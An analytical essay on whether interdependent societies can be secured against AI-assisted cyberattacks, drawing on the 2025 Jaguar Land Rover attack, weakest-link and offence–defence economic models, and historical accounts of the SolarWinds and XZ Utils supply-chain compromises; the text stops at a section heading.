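# Can complex societies be secured against AI-enabled attacks? Weakest links in supply chains, software and physical sites

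## What it means to secure a society of connected parts

Modern societies run on software, suppliers and physical sites that depend on one another and belong to different owners. A car plant needs parts from hundreds of firms, a hospital needs electricity and a records system, and nearly every organisation runs programs that somebody else wrote. Many people argue that such a society is only as secure as its weakest part, and that artificial intelligence (AI) makes weak parts easier to find and attack. In one British case from 2025, most of the organisations that lost money had not suffered a break-in themselves.

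In late August 2025, intruders broke into the internal computer systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of the largest manufacturers in the United Kingdom. JLR shut down its systems to limit the damage, and production and sales were immediately and severely disrupted, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025). Its plants at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton stopped production for about five weeks. JLR had been making close to 5,000 vehicles a week in Britain, and its production made up roughly 4% of British goods exports in the previous year, according to The Record, a computer security news site.

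Those plants had nearly a thousand direct suppliers, which in turn relied on thousands more. JLR cancelled or delayed the direct suppliers' orders, regardless of how good their own computer security was. It was also late in paying money it already owed them. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September, JLR wrote that it had added computing capacity for invoices and was working through a backlog of payments. Some suppliers cut pay and some laid off staff. At least one took out a loan with a personal guarantee to keep going. On 7 October, JLR (2025) announced that production would restart and that it would pay qualifying suppliers early to ease their cash flow.

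The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that grades incidents by the financial harm they do in Britain, estimated that the attack on JLR cost £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 British organisations. It judged the attack the most economically damaging cyber event the country had seen. More than half of the cost fell on JLR and the rest on its supply chain and local economies, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The Centre modelled these figures from what it knew by 17 October 2025, and they exclude JLR's overseas operations and foreign suppliers.

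By a rough calculation from the Cyber Monitoring Centre's model, the slow restart cost JLR more than the standstill did. The Centre put the loss to JLR's British manufacturing at £108 million for each week of complete standstill, or £540 million over five weeks. It then assumed that output would rise in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January 2026. The loss over those twelve or so weeks would average half the full weekly rate, for a total of about £650 million. This calculation ignores the overtime production that the Centre expected to recover a little of the loss.

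The suppliers lost their income because JLR's production lines stopped, so it hardly matters here whether the attackers used AI to get in. Muncaster (2026), in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*, mentions no use of AI, which is weak evidence that the attackers used none, since unusually few technical details have come out. Muncaster reported that the attackers seem never to have demanded a ransom, and that JLR's security chief at the time ruled out social engineering, meaning the tricking of staff into giving access away. New York Times reporters, in The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), wrote that investigators now believe Russians were behind the attack. The investigators cannot say whether the attackers worked for the Russian government, according to The Next Web's *Russian hackers were behind the Jaguar Land Rover attack* (2026).

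### Terms

A *component* is any part that others rely on, whether a program, a company, a device or a site. Both JLR and the software that processes its invoices are components. A *dependency* is a component that another cannot work safely without. Kojima Industries, a smaller firm that supplies Toyota, was a dependency for Toyota. In 2022 an attack on Kojima stopped all 14 of Toyota's Japanese factories for a day and held up about 13,000 vehicles, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR shuts IT systems, halts UK plant production after cyberattack*. A customer can also be a dependency, as JLR was for small suppliers that could not do without its business. Slaughter and May's *cyber supply chain risk but not as we know it* advises businesses to work out their dependencies in both directions, and warns that it is hard to know who supplies what beyond the first tier of suppliers.

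A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. For example, a login page might mistakenly admit anyone who leaves the password blank. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. In this example, the exploit is submitting a blank password, but real exploits can take an expert weeks to build. A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability, such as an update that makes the page reject blank passwords. A patch protects users only after they install it, and the *patch gap* is the time between when a flaw is discovered and when users install the fix.

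A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. For example, if criminals add their own code to a routine update of an accounting program, they can get into every firm that installs it. Despite the name, what happened to JLR's suppliers was not a supply-chain attack, because nobody used JLR to get into their computers.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre makes a related distinction between the JLR case and two earlier ones. WannaCry was malicious software that spread from one organisation to the next, so each victim had its own infected network to clean up. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident in which a fault in one security product disrupted thousands of firms at once. This was a *common-mode failure*, in which many components fail together because they share the same part. In the JLR case, only JLR's network had to fail, and the losses of 2025 reached everyone else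 through ordinary commerce. A firm can patch its own machines against an attack like WannaCry, and it can avoid buying the same product as everybody else, but it can do little about the failure of its main customer except hold cash and look for other customers.

The *offence–defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Suppose attackers spend an extra £1,000 on breaking into a company, and the company must spend £5,000 to bring its risk back to its previous level. The balance then favours the attacker by five to one. This ratio alone does not predict who wins, because that also depends on how much each side can spend. The ratio also varies by type of attack.

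### Three questions about being secure

People who ask whether a society can be secured may be asking whether defenders can prevent every break-in, whether the harm from break-ins can stay tolerable, or whether defenders can keep up as attackers' AI improves. Arguments often switch between these questions, but a "no" to one is not a "no" to the others.

Defenders almost certainly cannot prevent every break-in, with or without AI. In RUSI's *Hackers targeted JLR months before cyber attack that halted production* (2025), Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that any organisation of JLR's size would have vulnerabilities. Later reporting on JLR supports this. According to the New York Times investigation, as Muncaster relates it, a Jordanian hacker who goes by "Rey" had breached part of the same network independently of the Russians. If two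 unconnected intruders could get into one large company, nobody should expect 5,000 organisations to keep out every intruder. That would make the whole insecure only if a single break-in were enough to bring it down, which depends on how the parts are joined. Formal models of the weakest link address this question.

MacColl went on to say that what matters is how resilient a company is once somebody has got in, which is the question of tolerable harm. If JLR had returned to full production in six weeks instead of twelve, the cost would have been some £325 million lower by the arithmetic above, with the same number of break-ins. *Segmentation*, which means dividing a network so that a break-in at one point cannot spread, also limits the harm, because it lets a company shut down one plant and keep the others running. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring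 Centre, told the BBC that organisations should identify the networks that matter to them and protect these better, and then plan how they would cope if the networks failed.

Whether a loss is tolerable depends on who bears it. A loss of £1.9 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of what Britain produces in a year, and the country absorbed it, but a supplier with one customer and a month's cash may not survive five weeks without orders. The stakes also vary with the site. The Cyber Monitoring Centre observed that the JLR attack had not endangered lives as earlier incidents in healthcare had, and a standard of harm that suits car production would be a poor one for a hospital or a water company. Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable at each site. The owner of a component bears only part of the loss if it fails, so there is no reason to expect the owner to set the standard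 that those downstream would want.

Whether defence can hold its position is a question about change over time. If attackers' tools improve so much in a year that each pound buys twice as many attempts, defence holds its position when defenders can still keep break-ins and losses at their earlier level, at a price they are willing to pay. Society could still be badly protected, because the starting position may have been bad. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it was. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes a speech in which he blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", by which he meant, among other things, keeping systems in use after their makers have stopped supporting them. Conversely, break-ins could become more frequent while total harm falls, if recovery improves faster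 than attacks do. A statistic that shows more attacks this year than last is therefore evidence about one of these questions and may be very weak evidence about the other two.

### What AI changes in principle

Horne argued that the danger arises "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because long-tolerated vulnerabilities can now be found and used on a new scale. The NCSC takes the same view in its annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

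AI's most general effect is to lower the cost of an attempt. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a criminal has a 5% chance of extorting £20,000 from a small parts supplier, so an attempt is worth £1,000 on average. If it takes several days of a skilled person's time, at a cost of £3,000, the criminal would expect to lose money, and the supplier is safe even if it has done nothing about its security. If a model can make the attempt for £50 of computing, the same supplier becomes an attractive target, although its systems haven't changed. The cost of an attempt has long protected small, unremarkable organisations, and large organisations depend on some of them.

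Skill matters for a similar reason. When an attack needs rare expertise, few people can carry it out, and some of them have well-paid jobs and don't want to risk prison. A model that supplies the expertise makes the attack possible for everyone who had the motive but not the training. Speed matters mostly for the patch gap. A user who takes a month to install an update runs a modest risk if attackers need two months to build an exploit, and a serious one if they need a day. Slow patching was already dangerous. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, state-linked hackers have often got in through vulnerabilities that victims had not patched in time, even though a patch existed. And since software can run in many copies, an attacker can try a great many targets at once, whereas a human team facing 5,000 companies would start with the most promising one.

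None of this shows how large the effects are. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that real attackers are using AI, much of it from AI companies' own security analyses. We need tests and recent incidents to judge how well AI agents (models that plan and carry out many steps with software tools) can now attack a whole network.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The British government has begun doing this. A four-week trial called Project DROMOS grew into work on live government networks and turned up hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical, according to Martin. But while an attacker can act after finding a flaw and building an exploit, a defender who has found the flaw still has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing, and get it onto every machine that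 needs it, including some that belong to other people.

The NCSC nonetheless expects that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the environment in which the attack takes place. They can put sensors in it, rebuild it and define normal behaviour there, while an intruder has to work with whatever is found inside. The agency adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on direction, investment and discipline. The argument also works best for a single organisation defending its own network, whereas a society's parts have many owners. JLR's suppliers could change their own networks as they liked, but they lost their orders when a network belonging to JLR failed.

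## The weakest-link argument and the conditions under which it holds

The claim that a society is only as secure as its weakest part has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a system has n components that fail independently, each with probability p in a given year, and the system works only if every component works. The probability that the system gets through the year is then (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.001, each component fails about once in a thousand years, a level of reliability few real companies could promise. A system of 1,000 such components has only about a 37% chance of getting through the year. With 5,000 components, roughly the number of organisations that the attack on JLR affected, the chance is below 1%.

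For small p the formula is close to e^(−np), so the outcome depends on np, the expected number of failures. For the whole system to hold with probability 95%, p has to fall to about 0.00005, or one failure per component every 20,000 years. Each of the thousand owners must cut their failure rate by a factor of about twenty, and a single owner who refuses can keep the system from reaching 95%. If one component fails half the time, the system has at most a 50% chance of holding, however reliable the other 999 are.

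### When one failure is enough

The arithmetic is right, but the most doubtful premise is that the system needs every component. If it can lose any ten of its 1,000 components and still function, then with p = 0.001 and independent failures, the chance of losing more than ten in a year is roughly one in a hundred million. Toyota's factories could not run without Kojima, but a country can lose many of its firms for a week with little disruption. The argument therefore applies to dependencies that have no substitute, and n should count only those.

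If component failures are not independent, the system can be safer or less safe. Suppose all 1,000 components run the same program and fail only when it fails, again with probability 0.001. A system that needs every component now gets through the year 99.9% of the time instead of 37%. But any failure now takes out all 1,000 components, so for the system that could spare ten, the risk rises from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand. Sharing a program therefore helps a system that cannot lose any components but endangers one that could otherwise lose several, as most of an economy can. Anderson and Moore write in *The Economics of Information Security* that insurers dislike such risks for the same reason: when many firms use one system, a single flaw can lead them all to claim at once.

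Attackers can also make failures correlated. Suppose each component has a strength and an attacker can break every component weaker than some level. The system then holds exactly when its weakest component is above that level, which is the weakest-link structure in the strict sense. The formula (1 − p)^n is more pessimistic, because it allows even a strong component to fail by chance.

A second layer of protection can greatly reduce the risk without being close to perfect. If each component has an independent second layer that stops 95% of whatever gets past the first, p drops from 0.001 to 0.00005, the figure the thousand owners needed. This result depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose the second layer never fails on its own, but one in ten failures of the first disables both, perhaps because the same administrator's password opens the live system and its backups. Then p drops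 only to 0.0001, and the whole holds about 90% of the time.

### Who makes the effort

So far we have treated p as fixed, but in practice owners choose how much to spend on lowering it. Economists had studied a similar choice about public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they have paid, before anyone applied the idea to computers. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good may equal the smallest or the largest contribution rather than the sum. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own stretch of the flood wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. A city under missile attack, by contrast, may depend on the single best defensive shot.

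Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these structures to computer systems. In his model, each party gains a value v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs it c. The chance that the system works rises with the sum (total effort), the minimum (weakest link) or the maximum (best shot) of the parties' efforts. Each party chooses its effort considering only its own gain, so the outcome depends on the parties' ratios of value to cost, v/c. Under total effort and best shot, the party with the highest ratio does all the work. Under weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level and the others lower their effort to match.

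Suppose the system works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts, and a unit of effort costs either firm £1 million. A large manufacturer gains £20 million from a working system, and a small supplier gains £2 million. Acting alone, the manufacturer would buy 3.0 units, enough for a 95% chance, and the supplier would buy 0.7 units, enough for 50%. Under total effort or best shot, the manufacturer buys its 3.0 units, the supplier buys nothing, and the system works 95% of the time. Under weakest link, the supplier stops at 0.7 units. If the manufacturer still bought 3.0, it would spend £2.3 million more than it would by matching the supplier, and the chance would still be 50%, because the lower of the two efforts would still be 0.7.

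The two firms would do best together with 2.4 units each and a 91% chance, which would cost each of them a further £1.7 million. The manufacturer could pay both amounts and still gain nearly £5 million, so a strong party with money left over should spend it on the weak party's protection. A legal standard of care can achieve the same result. Varian showed that if a party that falls short of the best joint level must pay for the other's losses, both parties meeting that level is a stable outcome.

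Varian shows that when all parties in a weakest-link system have the same costs and benefits, they choose the effort that is best for the group, however many of them there are. Effort falls short when their costs and benefits differ. A larger group drawn from a varied population is more likely to include someone with higher costs or lower benefits, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, while a total-effort system becomes more reliable. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers, whose efforts add up, and fewer but better programmers, since one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link, because people who know that their own slackness lowers the whole group's result have a reason to contribute, and the most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental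 Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported experiments consistent with this theory.

The weakest-link argument also depends on who is harmed when the weakest party is compromised. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, give the example of a company network where one weak password can let an intruder through the perimeter and put everyone inside at risk. They contrast this with a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected party. A criminal who wants any thousand email accounts, and guesses the thousand weakest passwords, roughly fits the second game. Only the owners of those accounts are harmed, and their weak passwords don't undermine other owners' precautions. People often cite such crimes as proof that society is only as strong as its weakest link, but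 they are evidence only that poorly protected parties are themselves harmed.

Grossklags and his co-authors also separate protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, which reduces the losses from one. The value of self-insurance, such as keeping backups, does not depend on what other firms do, so a firm that relies on careless partners can still benefit from it. Spare cash would have served as self-insurance for JLR's suppliers.

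A single organisation also faces a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can choose among many ways in. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), modelled a defender who does not know which way in is easiest and an attacker who always takes the easiest one left. In an invented example, there are ten ways in, each costing £10,000 to close. Only three are worth attacking, but the defender can't tell which three. Closing all ten in advance costs £100,000. If the defender waits, it suffers three attacks at £15,000 each and closes each way in afterwards, for a total of £75,000. Waiting costs less, so a defender that looks negligent may be responding sensibly to its uncertainty about where attacks will come.

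Cheap AI attacks would change this calculation. If all ten ways in become worth attacking, waiting costs £250,000, while closing them in advance still costs £100,000. Waiting also makes sense only if the defender can survive an attack. A shop can learn from a fraud, but a dam operator should not wait for an attack to find out which control is weakest.

### Searching for flaws

Much of the contest over software consists of attackers and defenders searching for the same flaws. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an example of how badly this search can go for the defender. A large program has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code,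 dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson mistakenly writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Brian's ten million hours would yield 10,000 bugs, which is 1% of a million, so the chance is 1%. The printed figures would be right if Brian had ten times the hours. The correct figure strengthens Anderson's case, because Brian searches for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's bug. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, restates the example with consistent figures.

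Anderson considered three ways out of this trap. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy could still succeed with a hundred volunteers, or by swapping information with friends. A better compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a running program) might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that the companies behind the big software platforms would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract.

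He did not consider what happens if far more searching becomes possible. The chance that H hours of search find a flaw whose mean discovery time is T hours is 1 − e^(−H/T). For Brian, H/T is 0.01 and the chance is 1%. While H is much smaller than T, doubling H roughly doubles the chance. Once H is several times T, the chance is close to 100%. Suppose that AI multiplies both men's hours by the same factor, so that Brian still has 10,000 times as many, and that he immediately repairs every flaw he finds.

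| Search multiplied by | Flaws Paddy finds | Chance that Brian has found any given flaw | Flaws that only Paddy has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 300 | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Paddy's advantage grows until search takes a hundredth of the effort, and then it collapses. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, derived the same pattern from a simpler formula. If an attacker finds A and a defender finds D of N flaws at random, the attacker will have found, on average, A(N − D)/N flaws that the defender missed. With ten flaws, that average is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and zero if each finds all ten. They explain that at low levels of investment the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker, while at high levels the defender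 begins to cover everything. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate its forces on a gap if the defending army is too small to man its whole border.

The later swing to defence requires that a fully covered point is safe and that the defender can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that missile defence probably breaks the second condition. If two interceptors are fired at each missile and each misses 30% of the time, 9% of missiles get through. Ten missiles produce about one hit and a hundred produce nine, even though the defence has grown as fast as the attack. In this case, more spending on both sides always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave open whether deceptive emails to staff follow the missile pattern or the software pattern. The missile pattern seems more likely, because a defender can fix a software flaw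 permanently, but an employee who saw through one deceptive email may still fall for the next.

Even for software, the table understates Brian's difficulty, because it gives every bug the same mean discovery time. Real bugs vary greatly in how long they take to find. Testers find the easy ones early, so each further hour of testing turns up fewer. In the paper on open and closed systems, Anderson shows that over a wide range the rate of failures after t hours of testing and repair is then about K/t, where K reflects the quality of the original code. So a defender who tests a thousand times as much makes the attacker work a thousand times as long for each flaw. If AI has also made the attacker's search a thousand times faster, the attacker finds as many flaws as before. On this model, an equal speed-up for both sides favours neither, and the defender gains the advantage only when testers have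 found nearly all the bugs, including the obscure ones.

Which model is more accurate depends on whether finding bugs depletes the supply, and the older evidence is mixed. Eric Rescorla studied databases of reported vulnerabilities and concluded that discovery depletes it very slowly, if at all. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that discoveries of vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, an operating system, had declined over six years. As Anderson notes, software can therefore improve with age. But programmers also introduce new bugs as they add code, so defenders will run out of bugs to find only if they find them faster than programmers add them.

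If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. This would help defenders, because an attacker gains nothing from finding a flaw that the defender has already repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe think attackers' early advantage may therefore be smaller than their basic model implies. However, in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers' AI also makes defenders' AI less effective, an effect that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model lacks. This penalty is proportional to the amount of AI the defender has deployed, so it is zero at the start and grows as the arms race proceeds, and a defender who reasons from the first year's results would be too optimistic.

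Who counts as "the defender" also matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a system as one collective defender, so their model has a total-effort structure. This suits a widely used operating system, where anyone's discovery can lead to a repair for all, but it is a much worse fit for a water company's home-made billing program, because nobody but the company will look for flaws in it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this point to trailing-edge organisations, meaning those with old systems, few security staff and slow updates. Users of Apple's and Google's products benefit from some of what those companies spend on security, but many trailing-edge organisations also run their own software and equipment, which need separate investment. Apple's and Google's products could reach the last row of the table while these organisations are still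 in the first few rows, where cheaper search helps the attacker.

Defenders also can't count on being the only ones to get easier ways to find flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in unpredictable ways. It is also unrealistic to assume that Brian repairs flaws instantly. Anderson cites an old study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that customers reported them. An AI that finds flaws faster than people can fix them just adds to the backlog.

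### Barriers, alarms and recovery

Finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments from the literature for the attacker's advantage and nine for the defender's. One argument for the attacker's advantage is that attackers need only one success, and one for the defender's is that attackers must penetrate all defences. Both are true, because the first applies to a series of campaigns and the second to a single campaign. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send out data without looking unusual. A mistake at any stage can end that campaign, but the intruder can start another.

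Suppose there are five barriers and an attacker gets past each with probability one half. One campaign succeeds with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If AI lets the attacker run a hundred campaigns, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. Each extra barrier halves a campaign's chance of success, so seven more of the same quality bring the total risk from a hundred campaigns back below 3%. The defender can therefore offset a hundredfold increase in campaigns by little more than doubling the number of barriers. As with the second layer earlier, this works only if the barriers are independent, and some systems barely have a second one. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in widely used encryption software that let attackers read other people's private information directly from servers that ordinary users had to be able to reach.

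Lohn notes that a failed attempt may reveal an attacker's techniques or equipment to the defenders, a risk that remains even when computing is free. If each failed campaign has a 20% chance of exposing the attacker so thoroughly that no further attempts are possible, the attacker with a 1/32 chance per campaign succeeds before being exposed only 14% of the time, however many attempts the computing budget would allow. Defenders' willingness to investigate failed attacks, even when nothing was lost, can therefore matter as much as another barrier.

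The original formula favours the defender when intrusions can be detected. If an intruder must take ten steps inside a network and each has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of completing all ten undetected is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The attacker needs every step to go unnoticed, because a single alarm can expose the intrusion. Lohn's defensive list supports this. It includes defenders' control over their own networks, which the NCSC also counts as an advantage, and the time an attack takes. But an alarm helps only if somebody reads it and acts. Large companies have staff watching around the clock and small ones do not, and Lohn's offensive list includes the bureaucracy that may delay a decision to wipe an infected machine. AI that could reliably investigate alarms on its own would help small organisations most.

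The harm from a break-in depends on how soon the defender responds. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can spend money on discovering flaws before attackers use them or on responding faster to break-ins. When attacks were very cheap, the best policy was to put all the additional money into response. Compared with a defender who could add money only to discovery, this cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. When attacks were twice as expensive, the best policy was to spend on both. The chance of a compromise was then 58%, the same as for the defender limited to discovery, who had to buy more than twice as much of it. The modellers chose the parameters, so no real organisation can use these figures to divide its budget, but they show how a defender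 can be right to accept frequent break-ins.

Organisations can also limit the harm in advance. Lohn mentions secure backups, manual modes of operation and paper ballots. Defenders also avoid some connections because they are too dangerous, which is why no nuclear arsenal is connected to the open internet. AI could weaken this kind of resilience as well as strengthen it. If it replaces the people who know how to run a plant by hand, or the controls they would use, the plant will no longer have a working manual mode.

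Preventing break-ins across a whole society is a weakest-link problem when one unprotected entry point lets an intruder reach everyone. Detecting them is often closer to a best-shot problem, because one defender who recognises a new attack can warn all the others. Lohn observes that defenders far outnumber attackers and share such discoveries quickly, often through automatic antivirus updates. Even attackers contribute, since intelligence agencies break into their machines and the antivirus programs there pick up new techniques. AI that multiplies attempts therefore makes prevention harder but also gives defenders more chances to notice an attack, at least when attacks reuse the same methods. An attacker whose AI devised a new method for each victim would remove much of this benefit.

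In best-shot structures, everyone is tempted to leave the work to somebody else, as Harrison and Hirshleifer's theory predicts. A warning, like a patch, also protects only those who act on it.

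## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: attacks through trusted software suppliers

The usual advice for shortening the patch gap is to install updates promptly. In the supply-chain attacks on the American company SolarWinds and the volunteer project XZ Utils, attackers put their own code into the updates, so users who followed this advice installed that code. SolarWinds had more than 3,000 employees, while XZ Utils had one overworked *maintainer*, the person, often unpaid, who decides what goes into an open-source program (one whose code anyone can read and reuse).

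### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government departments use to monitor their networks. To do this, Orion needs access to most of the network. Administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Anyone who controlled an Orion server could often use it to take control of many other systems on the network.

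Intruders were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The government later identified them as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. How they got in remains unclear. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: a then-unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and tricking staff. It rules out a known vulnerability that SolarWinds had neglected to patch. For at least nine months the intruders studied the company's systems and read some of its staff's email. In October 2019 they added harmless code to Orion to test whether it would end up in the finished product.

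The intruders altered Orion during the build, the automated process that turns the source code programmers write into the files that customers' computers run. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes in *SUNSPOT* how the intruders' tool waited for a build to begin, swapped one source file for an altered version, and put the original back afterwards. The intruders left the stored source code alone, so a SolarWinds programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. The tool also contained several checks to stop it from causing a failed build, which would have led developers to look for the cause.

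SolarWinds then signed the altered file, as it did all its releases. In *code signing*, a software maker uses a secret key to attach a signature to each file, and the customer's computer checks the signature before accepting the file. A valid signature shows that somebody with the maker's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects customers against criminals who tamper with an update in transit or offer a fake one, but it does not show that the file was harmless when signed. The attackers had altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so their code carried a genuine signature, which gave customers who checked it more reason to trust the update.

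The altered updates were available from late March to early June 2020. The release notes listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, and about 33,000 of them used Orion, according to a company filing with the US financial regulator, reported by Krebs on Security (2020). Up to 18,000 downloaded an altered version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden code could not contact the attackers. On other servers, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks, then collected information about the network and sent it to the attackers, who decided which victims to pursue.

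SolarWinds estimates that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of the customers who had downloaded the update, or at most about one in 180. The company had an interest in a low number and based its estimate on a sample of internet traffic records, but the US government's estimates were similar. The victims included nine federal agencies.

One of them was FireEye, a company that investigates computer break-ins. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, FireEye's chief executive told the US House of Representatives (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). The staff followed up anyway and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone.

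About 100 people worked on the investigation. The earliest sign of the intruders was on a SolarWinds server, and after every other lead had run out, the investigators took the Orion update apart. It contained 18,000 files, and they had to work through over a million lines of machine-level code before they found the hidden code. Mandia told senators in February 2021 that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2022). FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December 2020 and the next day published signs that others could use to recognise the attack. By then the altered updates had been in use for almost nine months.

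### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

XZ Utils is file-compression software included in most versions of Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still running the project in 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code changes.

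In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More followed, and they too look harmless in retrospect. From April 2022 a correspondent called "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and "Dennis Ens" soon joined in. Both urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so both people were probably invented. Collin answered in June that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied with sympathy but added that "the community desires more". Three weeks after his first answer, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

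By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. Jia Tan also took over channels through which others might have raised an alarm, first receiving reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs and later gaining control of the project's website. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added malicious code disguised as test files, and released a new version the next day. Part of this code was only in the packaged release that makers of Linux versions download, not in the public source code that a volunteer might have read.

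The target was SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. On affected machines, the hidden code would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. SSH itself does not use XZ, but some versions of Linux, including Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, had modified their copies of SSH to work with another system component that did. The attacker could therefore have bypassed SSH's login checks through a compression program that SSH's developers had not chosen, even if those developers had made no mistakes.

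The hidden code had reached mostly test versions of Linux, including Debian's "unstable" and "testing" editions, Fedora's development edition and the beta of Fedora 40. Linux Compatible also lists notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo, but Cox points out that Arch and Gentoo had not made the modification to SSH that the attack needed. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, reinstalled all of its own machines that ran an affected version, although it had seen no evidence of tampering. To spread the code further, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu in the last week of March to adopt the newest release of XZ Utils, and a helper, probably another false identity, made the same request to Debian.

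Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack while trying to make his computer run faster. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), his post to a security mailing list, he wrote that he had noticed "a few odd symptoms" over several weeks. Logins used too much processing power, and a tool for checking programs' memory use reported errors. A login attempt that the server refused took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, but then found that the malicious code had come from the project itself. He warned Debian and other Linux distributors on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release, and posted publicly the next day.

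Code signing failed in the XZ attack too. Replying to Freund's post, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key and that nobody should trust even its older packages. The XZ project had given the attacker the authority to sign, whereas SolarWinds signed a file without knowing what was in it.

### A large vendor and one volunteer

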